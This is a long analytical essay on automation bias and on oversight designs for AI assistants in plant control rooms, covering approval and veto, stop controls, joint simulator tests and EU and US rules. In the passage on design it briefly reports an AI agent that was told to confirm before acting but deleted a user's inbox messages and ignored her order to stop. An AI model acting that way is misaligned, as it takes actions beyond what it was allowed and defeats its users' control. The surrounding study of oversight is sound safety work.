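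Operators also have less time to check advice, because a plant keeps changing while they read it, whereas the medical cases stayed the same while the doctors thought about them. But after a wrong action, an operator may see readings move in an unexpected direction and correct the mistake. Written procedures and colleagues may also help operators catch errors. It is therefore unclear whether follow rates in a control room would be higher or lower.

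Medicine has some early evidence about longer use, which the classic experiments did not test. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI for routine use in colonoscopies. When working without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before the introduction and 22.4% in the three months after. The patients or other conditions may have changed between the two periods, so the study does not prove that the doctors lost skill. If they did, a control room could face a similar problem whenever its assistant is out of service.

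Long use does not necessarily teach people how reliable a system is, either. Hundreds of US hospitals used a model meant to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An independent evaluation later found that it missed two-thirds of cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Sánchez points out that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they cannot easily judge a system's overall accuracy. Operators would have the same difficulty with an assistant that advises on a few unusual events each year.

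No published experiment appears to have tested how licensed control-room operators respond to wrong advice from a language model, so a designer has to choose from a very wide range of estimates for how often they would follow it. The earlier threshold formula can show the effect of that choice, using a benefit of 1 from correct advice and a harm of 200 from following wrong advice. If operators follow 5% of wrong recommendations, like the Berlin students who had already seen the aid fail, the gate should show advice with up to a 9% chance of being wrong. If they follow 80%, about the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated incorrectly after wrong suggestions, the limit falls to 0.6%.

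## Design choices that leave the decision with the operator

How often operators follow wrong advice depends partly on design choices, including who can carry out a recommendation, how long the operator has to refuse it and what else is on the screen. Most safeguards take time or effort, which operators can least spare in an emergency.

### An assistant that cannot act

The simplest safeguard is to give the assistant no connection to the equipment. A wrong recommendation can then do harm only if a person carries it out, and operators keep practising the manual steps. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight other agencies, notes that companies typically use language models in their business networks, sometimes on data exported from the plant. However, exported data may be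 out of date. A delay of a few minutes hardly matters for planning maintenance, but it could make advice useless in a fast-moving emergency.

Telling a connected assistant to wait for permission is a poor substitute for a design that makes it wait. Ting Yan, whose study of permission prompts was discussed earlier, describes a safety researcher who told an AI agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

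*Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (2026) also recommends enforcing limits outside the prompt. It tests language models that supervise a simulated chemical process themselves, and proposes software that blocks any intervention when the process would stay within its limits if left alone. With a cautious version of this block, the models ran the process without handing it to an operator 41% of the time, down from 100%. Generic alarm-response rules avoided shutdowns as well as the models did, which weakens the case for connecting a model to the equipment.

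### Approval or veto

A connected assistant can wait for the operator's approval before it acts, or it can announce an action and carry it out after a set time unless the operator vetoes it.

Software can enforce approval reliably. In simulations of robots that share a space with people, *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) reports that an approval step blocked every high-risk request that lacked approval. Without the step, all of these requests went ahead. But the researchers generated the approvals at random, so the test didn't measure whether people would approve the right requests.

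In Ting Yan's study, some participants set rules in advance, and for 114 of their 140 rules they chose to decide case by case. Even so, participants in the study often approved actions that went beyond the request.

Requiring only approval can also encourage operators to act hastily. In the life-support experiment by Manzey and colleagues, some participants had an aid that would carry out the repair once they confirmed it. They ordered the right repair an average of 21 seconds after the alarm, compared with about 28 seconds for participants who had to do more of the work themselves, even though all the aids gave the same diagnoses. The faster group seems to have saved time partly by checking less.

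A fixed veto period removes this reward for clicking quickly. In 2002, Lorenz et al. compared aids on an earlier version of the same simulation. One aid gave a diagnosis and recommended actions, which participants carried out themselves. Another carried out the actions unless the participant vetoed them. In 10% of the trials, the aid failed completely and participants had to find the fault alone. These failures slowed participants less if they were used to the veto aid than if they were used to the recommendation aid. Participants with the veto aid had also spent more time examining the system while the aid was working, apparently because they did not have to make the repairs.

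Manzey and colleagues doubt that the higher level of automation explains the extra checking. Only the veto aid came with a fixed waiting period, so the groups were under different time pressure, and participants improved a lot with practice. People may have checked more because they had to wait. If so, a short compulsory wait might also improve checking in an approval system, but neither experiment tested that. The failures were also obvious, because the aid stopped helping altogether, so the result does not show that people would veto a convincing wrong diagnosis.

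If the operator is too busy to respond, an approval system does nothing, while a veto system carries out the advice. With the earlier values of 1 for the benefit of correct advice and 200 for the harm of wrong advice, acting without a response is worthwhile only if the chance of error is below 1 ÷ 201, or about 0.5%. If correct advice prevents as much harm as wrong advice causes, the limit rises to 50%. A veto therefore suits actions that do little damage when unnecessary, such as starting a standby pump, and emergencies in which doing nothing is very dangerous.

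### Stop controls and changes to the threshold

A stop button may not stop everything the operator expects it to. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an AI agent that runs laboratory experiments. A person approves the method, candidate samples and budget once for each series of experiments, and can at any time withdraw the agent's permission to start runs by itself. A separate stop control cancels whatever the agent is doing, but it does not interrupt an injection the instrument has already started.

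A plant would have the same problem with a valve that is already moving. To be useful in an emergency, the button has to act on the equipment as well as the assistant. Designers also need to decide what position the equipment should end up in, because a half-open valve may be more dangerous than one that is fully open or closed.

The laboratory agent cannot approve its own experiments, exceed the budget or alter the record of its actions. For the same reason, an assistant in a plant should not be able to change the gate's threshold. Deciding which people should be able to change it is harder. Operators know the current situation best, but they may be tempted to loosen a gate that keeps interrupting them. In the earlier example of a control room where operators follow 43% of wrong advice, the right threshold was 0.011. Raising it to 0.048 would let through advice that is more than four times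 as likely to be wrong.

A reasonable rule would let the operator make the gate stricter at any time. Loosening it would require a written reason and the agreement of someone outside the shift, and the looser setting would expire when the shift ended. Researchers do not appear to have compared such rules in experiments. Bilal and colleagues, writing about computer networks, recommend that approval records name the operator on duty, the person with authority over each affected area and whoever is responsible after an incident. When an incident involves several teams, each needs to know which systems the others control.

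### What an operator needs in order to refuse

Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, discuss "meaningful human control", an idea from the debate about autonomous weapons. They argue that people need more than the authority to operate a system. They must also understand how it reaches its decisions, have enough time to make an informed choice and be able to intervene effectively, and responsibility for the outcome must be traceable. Liu and Xu acknowledge that the idea has no agreed definition and is closer to a philosophy of control than a theory that engineers can apply directly. Its conditions are still useful for checking whether an operator could really refuse advice.

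In an experiment reported in *Automated decision aids*, people looking for conflicts between aircraft took longer to reach the right answer despite wrong advice than they did on matching cases without an aid. A period that is long enough for an unaided decision may therefore be too short for an operator to reject wrong advice.

Operators also need quick access to evidence. Koster (2025), in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, studied the control room of TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid. Operators there must combine large amounts of data from scattered tools, often with little time. If checking a recommendation means opening three more programs, they will probably check less often. Bilal and colleagues suggest that an approval request should show what the action would change, which checks failed and what would trigger its reversal.

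An operator who refuses advice usually has to do something else, often by hand. CISA warns that people who depend on AI can lose the skills they need to run equipment without it, and the life-support experiment showed some sign of this with its most automated aid. Regular shifts without the assistant would give operators practice, but they would lose its help during those shifts.

The fourth requirement is to protect operators from unfair blame. If managers question every refusal of the assistant's advice but never an acceptance, accepting is safer for the operator's career even when the advice looks doubtful. A plant could reduce this pressure by reviewing samples of both and judging each decision by what the operator could have known at the time. Otherwise, an operator who had no real chance to check the advice may be blamed for the assistant's mistake.

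### Deciding before seeing the advice

Operators could also record their own judgement before the assistant shows its recommendation. This gives them something to compare the advice with, but they may become attached to their first answer and reject good advice.

*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Dong Yan, 2026) tested this on 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university. Participants read 12 descriptions of classroom situations and, for each, chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for it. An answer counted as correct only if both choices matched those of an expert panel. One description was about a student who rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading advice was to call on students at random, because the student's silence supposedly showed a lack of engagement.

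Yan randomly assigned 80 people to decide before seeing the advice, 80 to see the advice first and 80 to work without AI. GPT-4 drafted the recommendations, and Yan edited them so that half were correct and half misleading. Yan excluded people who failed an attention check or answered too fast, leaving 218 in the results.

| | Decided first | Saw the advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers with good advice | 65.2% | 66.2% |
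| Correct answers with misleading advice | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Misleading advice copied in full | 25.8% | 46.8% |

When the advice was misleading, people who decided before seeing it performed about as well as the group without AI, while those who saw it first performed worse than that group. If operators responded the same way, the follow rate would fall from 46.8% to 25.8%. With the earlier benefit of 1 and harm of 200, the gate could then show advice with up to a 1.9% chance of being wrong, instead of 1.1%.

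The small difference with good advice could be due to chance, but it matters if it is real, because most advice from a well-tested assistant is good. Deciding first would then lower accuracy by one percentage point when the advice is right and raise it by 16 when the advice is wrong, so it would improve average accuracy only if more than about 6% of the advice were wrong. A plant might still accept the lower accuracy, since following wrong advice can do far more harm than missing good advice.

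The experiment was very different from control work. The trainees had no deadline, chose from fixed answers and faced no consequences, and half the advice they saw was wrong. The experts' answers also depended partly on judgement. Only the people who saw the advice first received a prompt to reread the case before their final answer, so Yan cannot tell whether the benefit came from the order itself, the effort of producing an answer or some other difference between the procedures.

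A related design starts from the user's plan. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (Zhang and Reicherts, 2025) describes an investment experiment with two language-model assistants. One recommended funds and briefly explained each choice. The other asked people for their plan and reasons, then added points they had overlooked. With the second assistant, people made fewer trades and spread their money slightly better. But participants were evenly split on which assistant they preferred, because the direct recommendations gave them more new ideas. Some also found it hard to use suggestions that arrived after they had settled on a plan.

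### Showing several options

An assistant can show the operator several courses of action, with the evidence for and against each, instead of a single recommendation to accept or reject. TenneT uses this approach in GridOptions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) calls GridOptions the first AI-based decision-support tool in the control room of a transmission grid operator.

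*GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes software that searches for ways to relieve overloaded power lines by changing the connections inside nine substations. Operators use the software, which is not a language model, in the evening to plan for the next day. It calculates the power flows for a huge number of configurations and looks for good schedules under many different priorities. It then groups similar ones and picks out 20 to 30 that differ from one another.

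A table shows how heavily each schedule would load the lines, both normally and if any one component failed, and how many substations the operator would have to change. It also includes the default of leaving the substations in their usual configuration, so operators can see what they would gain from the changes. Relatively simple changes often reduced the load on congested lines by 10% to 20%.

Giving operators a choice of schedules adds to their work, because they have to understand an unfamiliar schedule before using it. Viebahn and colleagues found that a new set of schedules every day could overload operators, and that the full calculation could take too long. They therefore deployed the tool with a fixed shortlist, which they update about once a month after going through new schedules with the operators.

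Leyli-abadi and colleagues write that showing evidence for and against several options reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) did not test this claim in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, their study of all eight GridOptions users, who are senior operators. All eight completed the set tasks, some with help, and their average trust in AI tools was 69 out of 100. Three rated the tool very easy to use, but the researchers had picked two of those three for their excellent results. None of the operators faced poor advice or a stressful situation.

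A list of options can also hide an error that all the options share. Every GridOptions schedule depends on the same forecast of supply and demand. If a language model misdiagnoses a leak as a faulty sensor, the three actions it proposes may all address the sensor. The list would protect the operator better if it included the main alternative diagnosis and a reading the operator could use to tell the two apart.

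### Explanations and stated uncertainty

An explanation is most useful when it makes a recommendation easier to check. In a study that Zhang and Reicherts describe, airline pilots said they would not trust AI blindly, but they also rejected reviewing every recommendation. A long justification can add to the amount they have to review. In two other studies by the same group, people relied on AI appropriately for easy decisions but far too much for hard ones, because the recommendation did little to help them understand the problem.

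The group then tried a different kind of software to help pilots who had to divert to another airport. It gathered information about nearby airports in one table and highlighted possible problems at each. Pilots over-relied less on these local hints than on a direct recommendation, and took about as long to decide. They decided faster only when they had both, because the hints had already given them most of what they needed to judge the recommendation. The review gives no figures for these effects and covers the group's own designs. It is still the most relevant evidence on explanations because the participants were professionals making an operational decision.

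A control-room display should probably show the assistant's advice next to the live readings that support or contradict it. The readings should come directly from the plant's instruments, since a language model might copy a figure wrongly or leave out one that contradicts its advice.

Stating a probability can help people decide how much checking a recommendation needs. In the aircraft-conflict experiment, people trusted an aid that was right 75% of the time less than one that was right 95% of the time, and its advice affected their choices less. This shows that people adjust to an aid's overall reliability, but not how they would use a different probability for each recommendation. Those probabilities would mislead them if the model were badly calibrated. "80% likely to be a leak; the outlet flow would confirm it" is also more useful than "80% likely to be a leak", because the operator then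 knows what to check.

### Warnings when the assistant is unsure

A system could warn the operator before it reaches the limits of its ability. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe a proposal for power grids in which the assistant sends an alarm in advance when it has low confidence in its actions, so that the operator has time to study the situation before having to take over. Each warning adds another alarm, so the assistant would have to send warnings sparingly.

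Such warnings do not catch mistakes the model makes confidently, and operators may take the absence of a warning as a sign that the advice is sound. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* proposes a check independent of the model's confidence, in which software compares the measured levels and pressures with the predicted effects of earlier actions. If they diverge, the software hands control to fixed safety logic or to an operator. An advisory assistant could similarly report that the pressure has not fallen as it predicted, but this would reveal the mistake only after the operator had followed the advice.

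### Learning where a tool goes wrong

Operators can also learn from experience when to distrust a tool. For *Trustworthy AI*, Procter and Rouncefield (2025) observed air traffic controllers in two UK operations rooms and trainees in simulators, and talked with 12 controllers and with instructors. The controllers use software that predicts when aircraft will come too close to each other.

One controller said at least half of the possible conflicts one tool showed for a climbing aircraft were never conflicts, so controllers had to get good at "weeding out" the false ones. Another said a tool was "spot on" 90% of the time, but he or she was careful in certain situations, having "been caught out here before". Controllers also exchange tips with colleagues on their shift, and different shifts use the same tools in different ways.

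Procter and Rouncefield conclude that a tool can be useful without being perfectly reliable if its users know where it tends to fail. They describe this knowledge as a map with areas of higher and lower trust. Such a map is more useful than a single level of trust, which could make a controller doubt good predictions too much and bad ones too little. The study relies on observation and conversation, and did not measure how often controllers dismissed a real conflict or accepted a wrong prediction.

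Controllers have good conditions for this kind of learning because they see many predictions and soon find out whether the aircraft were on course for a conflict. An operator who consults a language model about a few unusual faults a year gets far less practice, and an update to the model can change where it fails. A plant could help by circulating examples of the assistant's mistakes, letting operators try a new version in the simulator, and including deliberate failures in training. It should also encourage shifts to share what they have learned, while watching for habits that spread without good reason.

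### A valve to open within four minutes

Any of these safeguards can be hard to apply to some decisions. *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020) describes a scenario in which the operator has a couple of minutes to decide whether to take the only preventive action available for a forecast incident.

Suppose the pressure in a tank will reach its limit in four minutes, and an assistant recommends opening a vent valve. The valve needs 60 seconds after the command to move and stop the pressure from rising, so the operator has 180 seconds to decide. Two instruments can show whether the diagnosis is right, and each takes 37 seconds to check, the time the simulated operator in the nuclear study needed for one reading.

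The other times are invented. The operator needs 10 seconds to read the advice (30 seconds for three options), 20 seconds to open the valve through the control screens, 5 seconds to approve or refuse, and 10 seconds to record a judgement. The last column of the table uses the earlier formula for the chance of running out of time, with a spread of 0.28.

| Design | What the operator does | Median time | Chance of taking over 180 s |
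|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant cannot act | Reads the advice, checks two instruments, opens the valve | 104 s | 2.5% |
| Approval | Reads the advice, checks two instruments, approves | 89 s | 0.6% |
| Decide first, advice agrees | Checks two instruments, records a judgement, reads the advice, opens the valve | 114 s | 5% |
| Decide first, advice disagrees | The same, but checks a third instrument before acting | 151 s | 27% |
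| Three options | Reads the options, checks two instruments, opens the valve | 124 s | 9% |
| Three options, hard to separate | The same, but checks a third instrument before acting | 161 s | 35% |
| Live readings beside the advice | Reads the advice and both readings (30 s), opens the valve | 50 s | Below 0.1% |

With a veto, the valve may open before the operator has finished checking. Reading the advice, checking both instruments and refusing takes 89 seconds. If the veto period is 90 seconds, the operator has a 48% chance of being too late to refuse. A period of 150 seconds reduces this to 3%, but if the advice is correct, the pressure then stops rising only 30 seconds before it would have reached the limit. A stop button that affects only the assistant would not help once the valve is moving. The operator would have to close the valve again, which takes another 20 seconds plus the time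 the valve takes to move.

A slow gate would make all of these designs much harder to use. If the gate held the advice back for two minutes to run a simulation, the operator would have 60 seconds left, and the chance of running out of time in the approval design would rise from 0.6% to 92%. If the assistant reported its uncertainty about the tank a minute earlier, the chance of running out of time would fall from 27% to 5% for an operator who then disagreed with its advice.

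Stating the assistant's uncertainty adds a few seconds of reading, though it could save time if it showed the operator which instrument to check first. But an operator who skipped the instrument checks because the assistant reported 98% confidence would be relying entirely on that figure.

In this example, putting the live readings next to the advice saves 54 seconds, while letting the assistant open the valve saves only 15. Making the evidence easier to reach can therefore save more time than letting the assistant act.

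Even with the fast design, people can look at contradictory readings without taking them in, as some students in the life-support experiment did. Before opening this valve, the operator could mark whether each reading fits the diagnosis. If that took 10 seconds, the total would be 60 seconds, leaving two minutes to investigate a reading that did not fit. Deciding first and comparing several options suit slower problems better, such as planning the next day's power flows or finding the cause of a gradual leak.

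## Testing the gate and operator together, and what regulators require

A gate and its operators can perform badly together even if the gate does well on recorded errors and the operators do well without it. To test them together, a plant has to put trained operators in a simulator with the complete system and let some wrong advice reach them. Some official rules require evidence that people can control a system, while others specify only who must be in the control room.

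### Why the separate figures cannot simply be multiplied

Suppose an assistant makes 10,000 recommendations, of which 200 are wrong, and operators without a gate follow 21% of the wrong ones and so take 42 wrong actions. A gate that catches 90% of the errors, like the better checker described earlier, lets 20 through. If operators still follow 21% of those, they take about 4 wrong actions. But if they become less watchful because they rarely see an error, and follow 75%, they take 15.

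This is an illustration and not a forecast, although both follow rates are close to ones measured in the Berlin experiments.

The expected number of wrong actions is

wrong recommendations × P(gate passes | wrong) × P(operator follows | wrong, passed, gate in use)

Multiplying these three figures gives the right result only if the last one comes from a test with the gate in place. Without the gate, operators see different errors and have more reason to check them.

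| | Wrong advice reaching operators | Wrong actions at a 21% follow rate | Wrong actions at a 75% follow rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 200 | 42 | 150 |
| Gate that catches half | 100 | 21 | 75 |
| Gate that catches 90% | 20 | 4 | 15 |

A gate reduces wrong actions only if its miss rate times the follow rate with the gate is lower than the follow rate without it. The gate that catches 90% of errors always meets this condition here, because even if operators followed all 20 errors it misses, they would take fewer than 42 wrong actions. The gate that catches half meets it only if operators follow fewer than 42% of the errors it misses. If they follow 75%, they would take 75 wrong actions, compared with 42 if they had no gate and stayed as careful as before.

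The table does not include false stops. The better checker stopped 490 correct recommendations to catch 180 wrong ones. With the earlier values of 1 for the benefit of correct advice and 200 for the harm of following wrong advice, avoiding 27 wrong actions (42 − 15) is worth 5,400, while stopping the correct recommendations loses 490, so the gate is still worthwhile. This could change in an emergency, when losing one correct recommendation may do serious harm.

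### Designing a joint test

A plant could randomly assign licensed crews to three groups. The first would work with the usual alarms and procedures, the second would also have the assistant, and the third would have both the assistant and the gate. Comparing the second and third groups would show what the gate adds. Comparing either with the first would show whether the assistant helps, which several of the medical experiments could not.

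The scenarios should run on the plant's training simulator and include the secondary alarms, phone calls and questions from colleagues that compete for attention in a real event. Most of the advice has to be correct, because crews that see many errors will become more suspicious than they would be of a good assistant. Giving each crew one wrong recommendation after many correct ones provides the cleanest measurement. Researchers should report any later errors separately, because a crew that has already seen one will be more suspicious.

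The planted errors should be mistakes the assistant has actually made, sorted by whether the gate passes them. Crews without the gate would receive both sorts, and crews with the gate only those that pass. This can show why the follow rate rises. To continue the example with more invented figures, suppose crews without the gate follow 17% of the 180 errors the gate would have caught and 57% of the 20 it would have passed. They still take 42 wrong actions in total, or 21% of the 200. If crews with the gate follow 75% of the same 20, the increase from 21% to 57% comes from the remaining errors being more convincing, and the increase from 57% to 75% comes from the crews being less watchful. Training with deliberate failures might restore some watchfulness. Convincing errors require a better checker, or a display that makes the contradictory readings easier to see.

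Other scenarios should cover harm that a gate can do without passing wrong advice. In one, the gate could question a correct and urgent recommendation. In another, the assistant could fail to mention a fault. In a third, the gate could stop working halfway through.

The most important measure is harm, such as whether the simulated plant crosses a safety limit and for how long. Researchers should also record the delay between the first alarm and the right action. To measure how operators check the advice, they can log which readings operators open and then pause the simulator to ask what the readings showed, as in the second life-support experiment. They should not count departures from the advice as errors in themselves, because that would penalise operators who catch the planted mistakes.

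The number of crews a test needs depends on the size of the effect. By the usual formula, a dozen or so crews per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the follow rate from 21% to 75%. Detecting a rise from 21% to 30% would take more than 360 crews per group. That is far more than one plant has, so plants with similar control rooms would have to pool their results.

*AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026) supports testing the whole system. The paper comes from the Halden Project, an international research programme on people and technology in nuclear plants. Bye argues that the requirements for validating a system with its users should stay the same whatever technology it uses, and that designers should define the operator's role from the start and test it in simulated conditions.

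### How much a clean record proves

If each trial has a probability p of failure, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence, which is about 3 ÷ n. No failures in 3,000 trials therefore shows only that the rate is below about 0.1%. Showing that it is below one in a million would take about three million failure-free trials.

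One failure in 3,000 trials raises the upper limit to about 0.16%, and the plant would then need about 4,700 trials in total to bring it back to 0.1%.

A safe system can also fail such a test by bad luck. In the example, operators take about 4 wrong actions per 10,000 recommendations if the follow rate stays at 21%. That is less than half of the 10 allowed by the 0.1% target, but the chance of getting through 3,000 recommendations without a wrong action is 28%. At 15 wrong actions per 10,000, which is above the target, the chance is about 1%.

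The trials also have to be independent, and outcomes for the same crew usually are not, because a crew that checks carefully is likely to do so every time. Suppose 30 crews receive 100 recommendations each and the outcomes within a crew have a correlation of 0.1. The 3,000 recommendations are then equivalent to roughly 3,000 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.1) = 275 independent ones, and a record with no failures shows only that the failure rate is below about 1.1%.

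Most of these trials would provide little evidence about automation bias, because only about 60 of 3,000 ordinary recommendations would be wrong and the better gate would pass only about six of those. It is more efficient to measure the gate's miss rate on recorded errors, which requires no operators, and to measure the follow rate by planting errors that pass the gate. If 40 operators each receive one such error and 30 follow it, the true follow rate is probably between about 60% and 86%. If the gate passes 20 errors per 10,000 recommendations, operators would then take 12 to 17 wrong actions.

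This range assumes the gate's miss rate is known. If the plant knew only that the gate had caught 18 of 20 recorded errors, as in the earlier checker example, between 2 and 64 of the 200 errors might pass, and operators might take between 1 and 55 wrong actions. In this case, reviewing more recorded errors would reduce the uncertainty more than testing more operators.

### Assessing AI agents like trainee controllers

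Failures are rare, so a test that only counts them leaves out most of what a system does. Expert graders can also judge how well the system works when nothing goes wrong. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) tested two AI agents this way. They adapted the assessment that NATS, a UK air traffic control company, uses for controllers in the first stage of training.

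The assessment is part of a five-month course based on UK aviation regulations. Trainees practise on about 30 simulated exercises in a fictional area of airspace and then take an exam on exercises they have not seen. Carvell and colleagues recreated the exercises in a digital twin. They held workshops with controllers and instructors over a year and worked out which of the course's practical objectives should apply to an AI agent.

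One agent, Hawk, follows rules written from interviews with experts. The other, Falcon, uses optimisation to search for safe and efficient routes. Neither is a language model. Each controlled simulated aircraft by itself in three hidden 30-minute exercises. Instructors watched each run, wrote a report and graded the agent on a four-point scale in each area. A certified assessor then gave a final verdict based on all the reports. A candidate must be satisfactory in every area to pass.

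| Area | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling aircraft | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination with neighbouring sectors | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

In their comments on safety, the assessors reported no loss of separation by either agent, meaning that aircraft always stayed at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. But they listed one unsafe instruction by Hawk and six failures to ensure separation. The course teaches controllers to ensure separation by giving instructions that keep aircraft safe even if the controller gives no further ones and the wind or a pilot's reaction is not as expected. A test that counted only losses of separation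 would have missed Hawk's errors.

Three half-hour runs are far too few to estimate an accident rate, but they were enough to reveal a repeated fault in technique. Graders could look for such faults when testing operators with an assistant. For example, even when a crew's diagnosis was right, they could note whether the crew had looked for evidence against it.

This only works if the graders agree with one another. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 recorded runs, some by AI agents and others by human trainees. Their scores had an average rank correlation of 0.59, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and they agreed about as well on machines as on people. Carvell and colleagues call this agreement strong, and it was clearly better than chance, but it still allows substantial differences between graders, so a plant should not rely on a single grader.

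Hawk's developers revised it after reading the first round of comments, and its results improved. If the second round used the same three exercises, some of the improvement may not carry over to others.

The assessment left out communication and human factors, and no human controller took advice from the agents. Even a pass would therefore show only that an agent could control simulated traffic at the level of a basic course, not whether a controller could recognise the agent's mistakes.

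### Resting the safety case on conventional protection

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Because an AI system's reliability is hard to prove, its designers may prefer a safety case that does not depend on that reliability. Bye points out that the safety claim can rest on traditional systems that run in parallel, such as a reactor's automatic shutdown system. The AI then has to stay within known limits, and other equipment has to contain the consequences if the AI fails.

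Bye contrasts AI engineers' talk of 94% correct answers with nuclear process control, where required failure rates are around one in a million. The figures measure different things, because a wrong answer does not necessarily cause a plant failure. Still, a 6% error rate is 60,000 times as high as one in a million, so it is understandable that a designer would want to base the safety case on something other than the model.

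An example with invented numbers shows how much automatic protection systems can reduce the risk of an accident. Suppose that, with a gate, operators take 15 wrong actions per 10,000 recommendations, one in ten of these would cause an accident without automatic protection, and the protection fails once in 10,000 demands. The chance of an accident per recommendation is then 0.0015 × 0.1 × 0.0001, or about one in 67 million. If operators took 42 wrong actions per 10,000 recommendations without the gate, the chance would still be only about one in 24 million.

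This calculation again multiplies separate figures, so it fails if the wrong advice also affects the protection system. If just 1% of the dangerous actions disabled that system, for example because the assistant had diagnosed a false alarm, this would add a risk of about one in 670,000, 100 times the original figure. Similarly, at Three Mile Island in 1979, emergency cooling started automatically, but the operators reduced it because they had misunderstood the state of the reactor.

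A plant that relies on conventional protection should therefore prevent anyone from disabling it on the assistant's advice alone. This approach also requires a safe state to fall back on. A reactor can shut down, although it still needs cooling. But an air traffic controller cannot stop aircraft in flight, and disconnecting part of a power grid can itself endanger people.

An adviser's influence is also hard to limit. A controller for one tank has a fixed set of inputs and outputs, but an operator might act on a language model's answer using almost any equipment in the control room. Bye notes that tools for searching past events raise few regulatory concerns while engineers use them away from the control room, but raise more once they start advising operators during an event. NIVA's assistants could raise the same concerns, without any change to their software, if staff began to consult them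 during a fault.

### What the EU's AI Act asks for

The AI Act's *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output in any situation, and stop the system in a safe state. Providers must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, particularly when a system makes recommendations.

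These requirements go well beyond having a person present, but Article 14 does not require a trial. It sets no maximum follow rate and specifies no test with wrong advice. Its requirement on automation bias is about awareness, but a warning did not stop people in the life-support experiment from following wrong diagnoses. For remote biometric identification, the article generally requires two people to verify a match before anyone acts on it, but it has no such rule for a power grid.

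The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, keeps the requirement that technical documentation demonstrate compliance. A provider would therefore have to justify a claim that people can oversee its system effectively. A joint simulator test would be strong evidence, but a provider might try to meet the requirement by describing the display, the training and the stop button.

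None of this is in force yet for high-risk systems. The same amendment sets the start date at 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes critical infrastructure, and at 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. A system already in service on its start date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but one intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Replacing an assistant's language model might count as a significant change, since the gate then needs recalibrating.

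Companies that provide or use AI systems must already take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI. However, under the amended text they do not have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge, so running a course could be enough even if it did not change how operators handle wrong advice.

### Whether an adviser counts as high-risk

Under the EU AI Act, an AI system in critical infrastructure is high-risk only if it is intended as a safety component. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the law firm McCann FitzGerald's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, the system must also help to manage or operate critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The authorities must also have designated the organisation using it as a critical entity. Chemical plants are not among the listed types of infrastructure,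 although other parts of the Act may cover some of their equipment.

In its draft, the European Commission interprets "safety component" narrowly. One example in the draft is an AI system that predicts power outages and warns a grid control centre, whose operator can then switch loads to prevent them. The Commission classes this system as not high-risk because it only adds to the operator's options and a false warning does not itself cause an outage.

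A wrong warning can do harm even when an operator takes part in the decision, because of automation bias. An operator who believes a false warning may switch loads unnecessarily and weaken the grid, which would be a commission error. One who has come to rely on the warnings may miss a problem the system does not report. Other safeguards make both outcomes less dangerous.

The boundary is also hard to apply. One system that McCann FitzGerald lists as high-risk detects anomalies in grid data to monitor critical functions such as grid stability and shutdown procedures. A control-room assistant might do this and also predict outages. The Commission says its examples are not exhaustive and may change.

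The amended Act, which came after the draft, can be read more broadly. It excludes systems used solely for aspects of user assistance unrelated to safety, but includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. An assistant that helps operators respond to faults could therefore be included. The gate might qualify even more easily, because the Act's definition covers components intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. A provider could then face stricter rules for selling the assistant with a gate than without one, unless regulators treat the whole arrangement as a single system.

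Most of the amended Act's requirements, including Article 14, do not apply to products under certain sectoral laws, such as those on civil aviation. Instead, the Act amends the EU's aviation law with effect from 27 July 2026, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 108* shows. The Commission must take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes detailed aviation rules for AI safety components. Whether an adviser to air traffic controllers needs evidence from a joint test will depend on those rules. The UK assessment of Hawk and Falcon collects evidence of performance, but it is a research framework that the regulator has not adopted for approving AI.

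### Who may operate a US reactor

US law is stricter about who may touch a reactor's controls. Part 53 of the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, is a new set of rules for commercial reactors. Under these rules, with some exemptions, a plant may let only a licensed operator, a senior operator or a "generally licensed reactor operator" manipulate the controls, depending on the plant. The eCFR text on operator licensing defines controls as equipment that, when manipulated, directly affects the reactor's power level or its reactivity, which determines whether the chain reaction speeds up or slows down.

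These rules do not restrict an assistant that only recommends moving a control rod, because it does not manipulate anything. They ensure that a qualified person moves the rod, but not that this person has checked the advice. A licence is evidence that someone can run the plant competently. It is evidence of how well they handle wrong advice from an assistant only if their training or exam included such advice.

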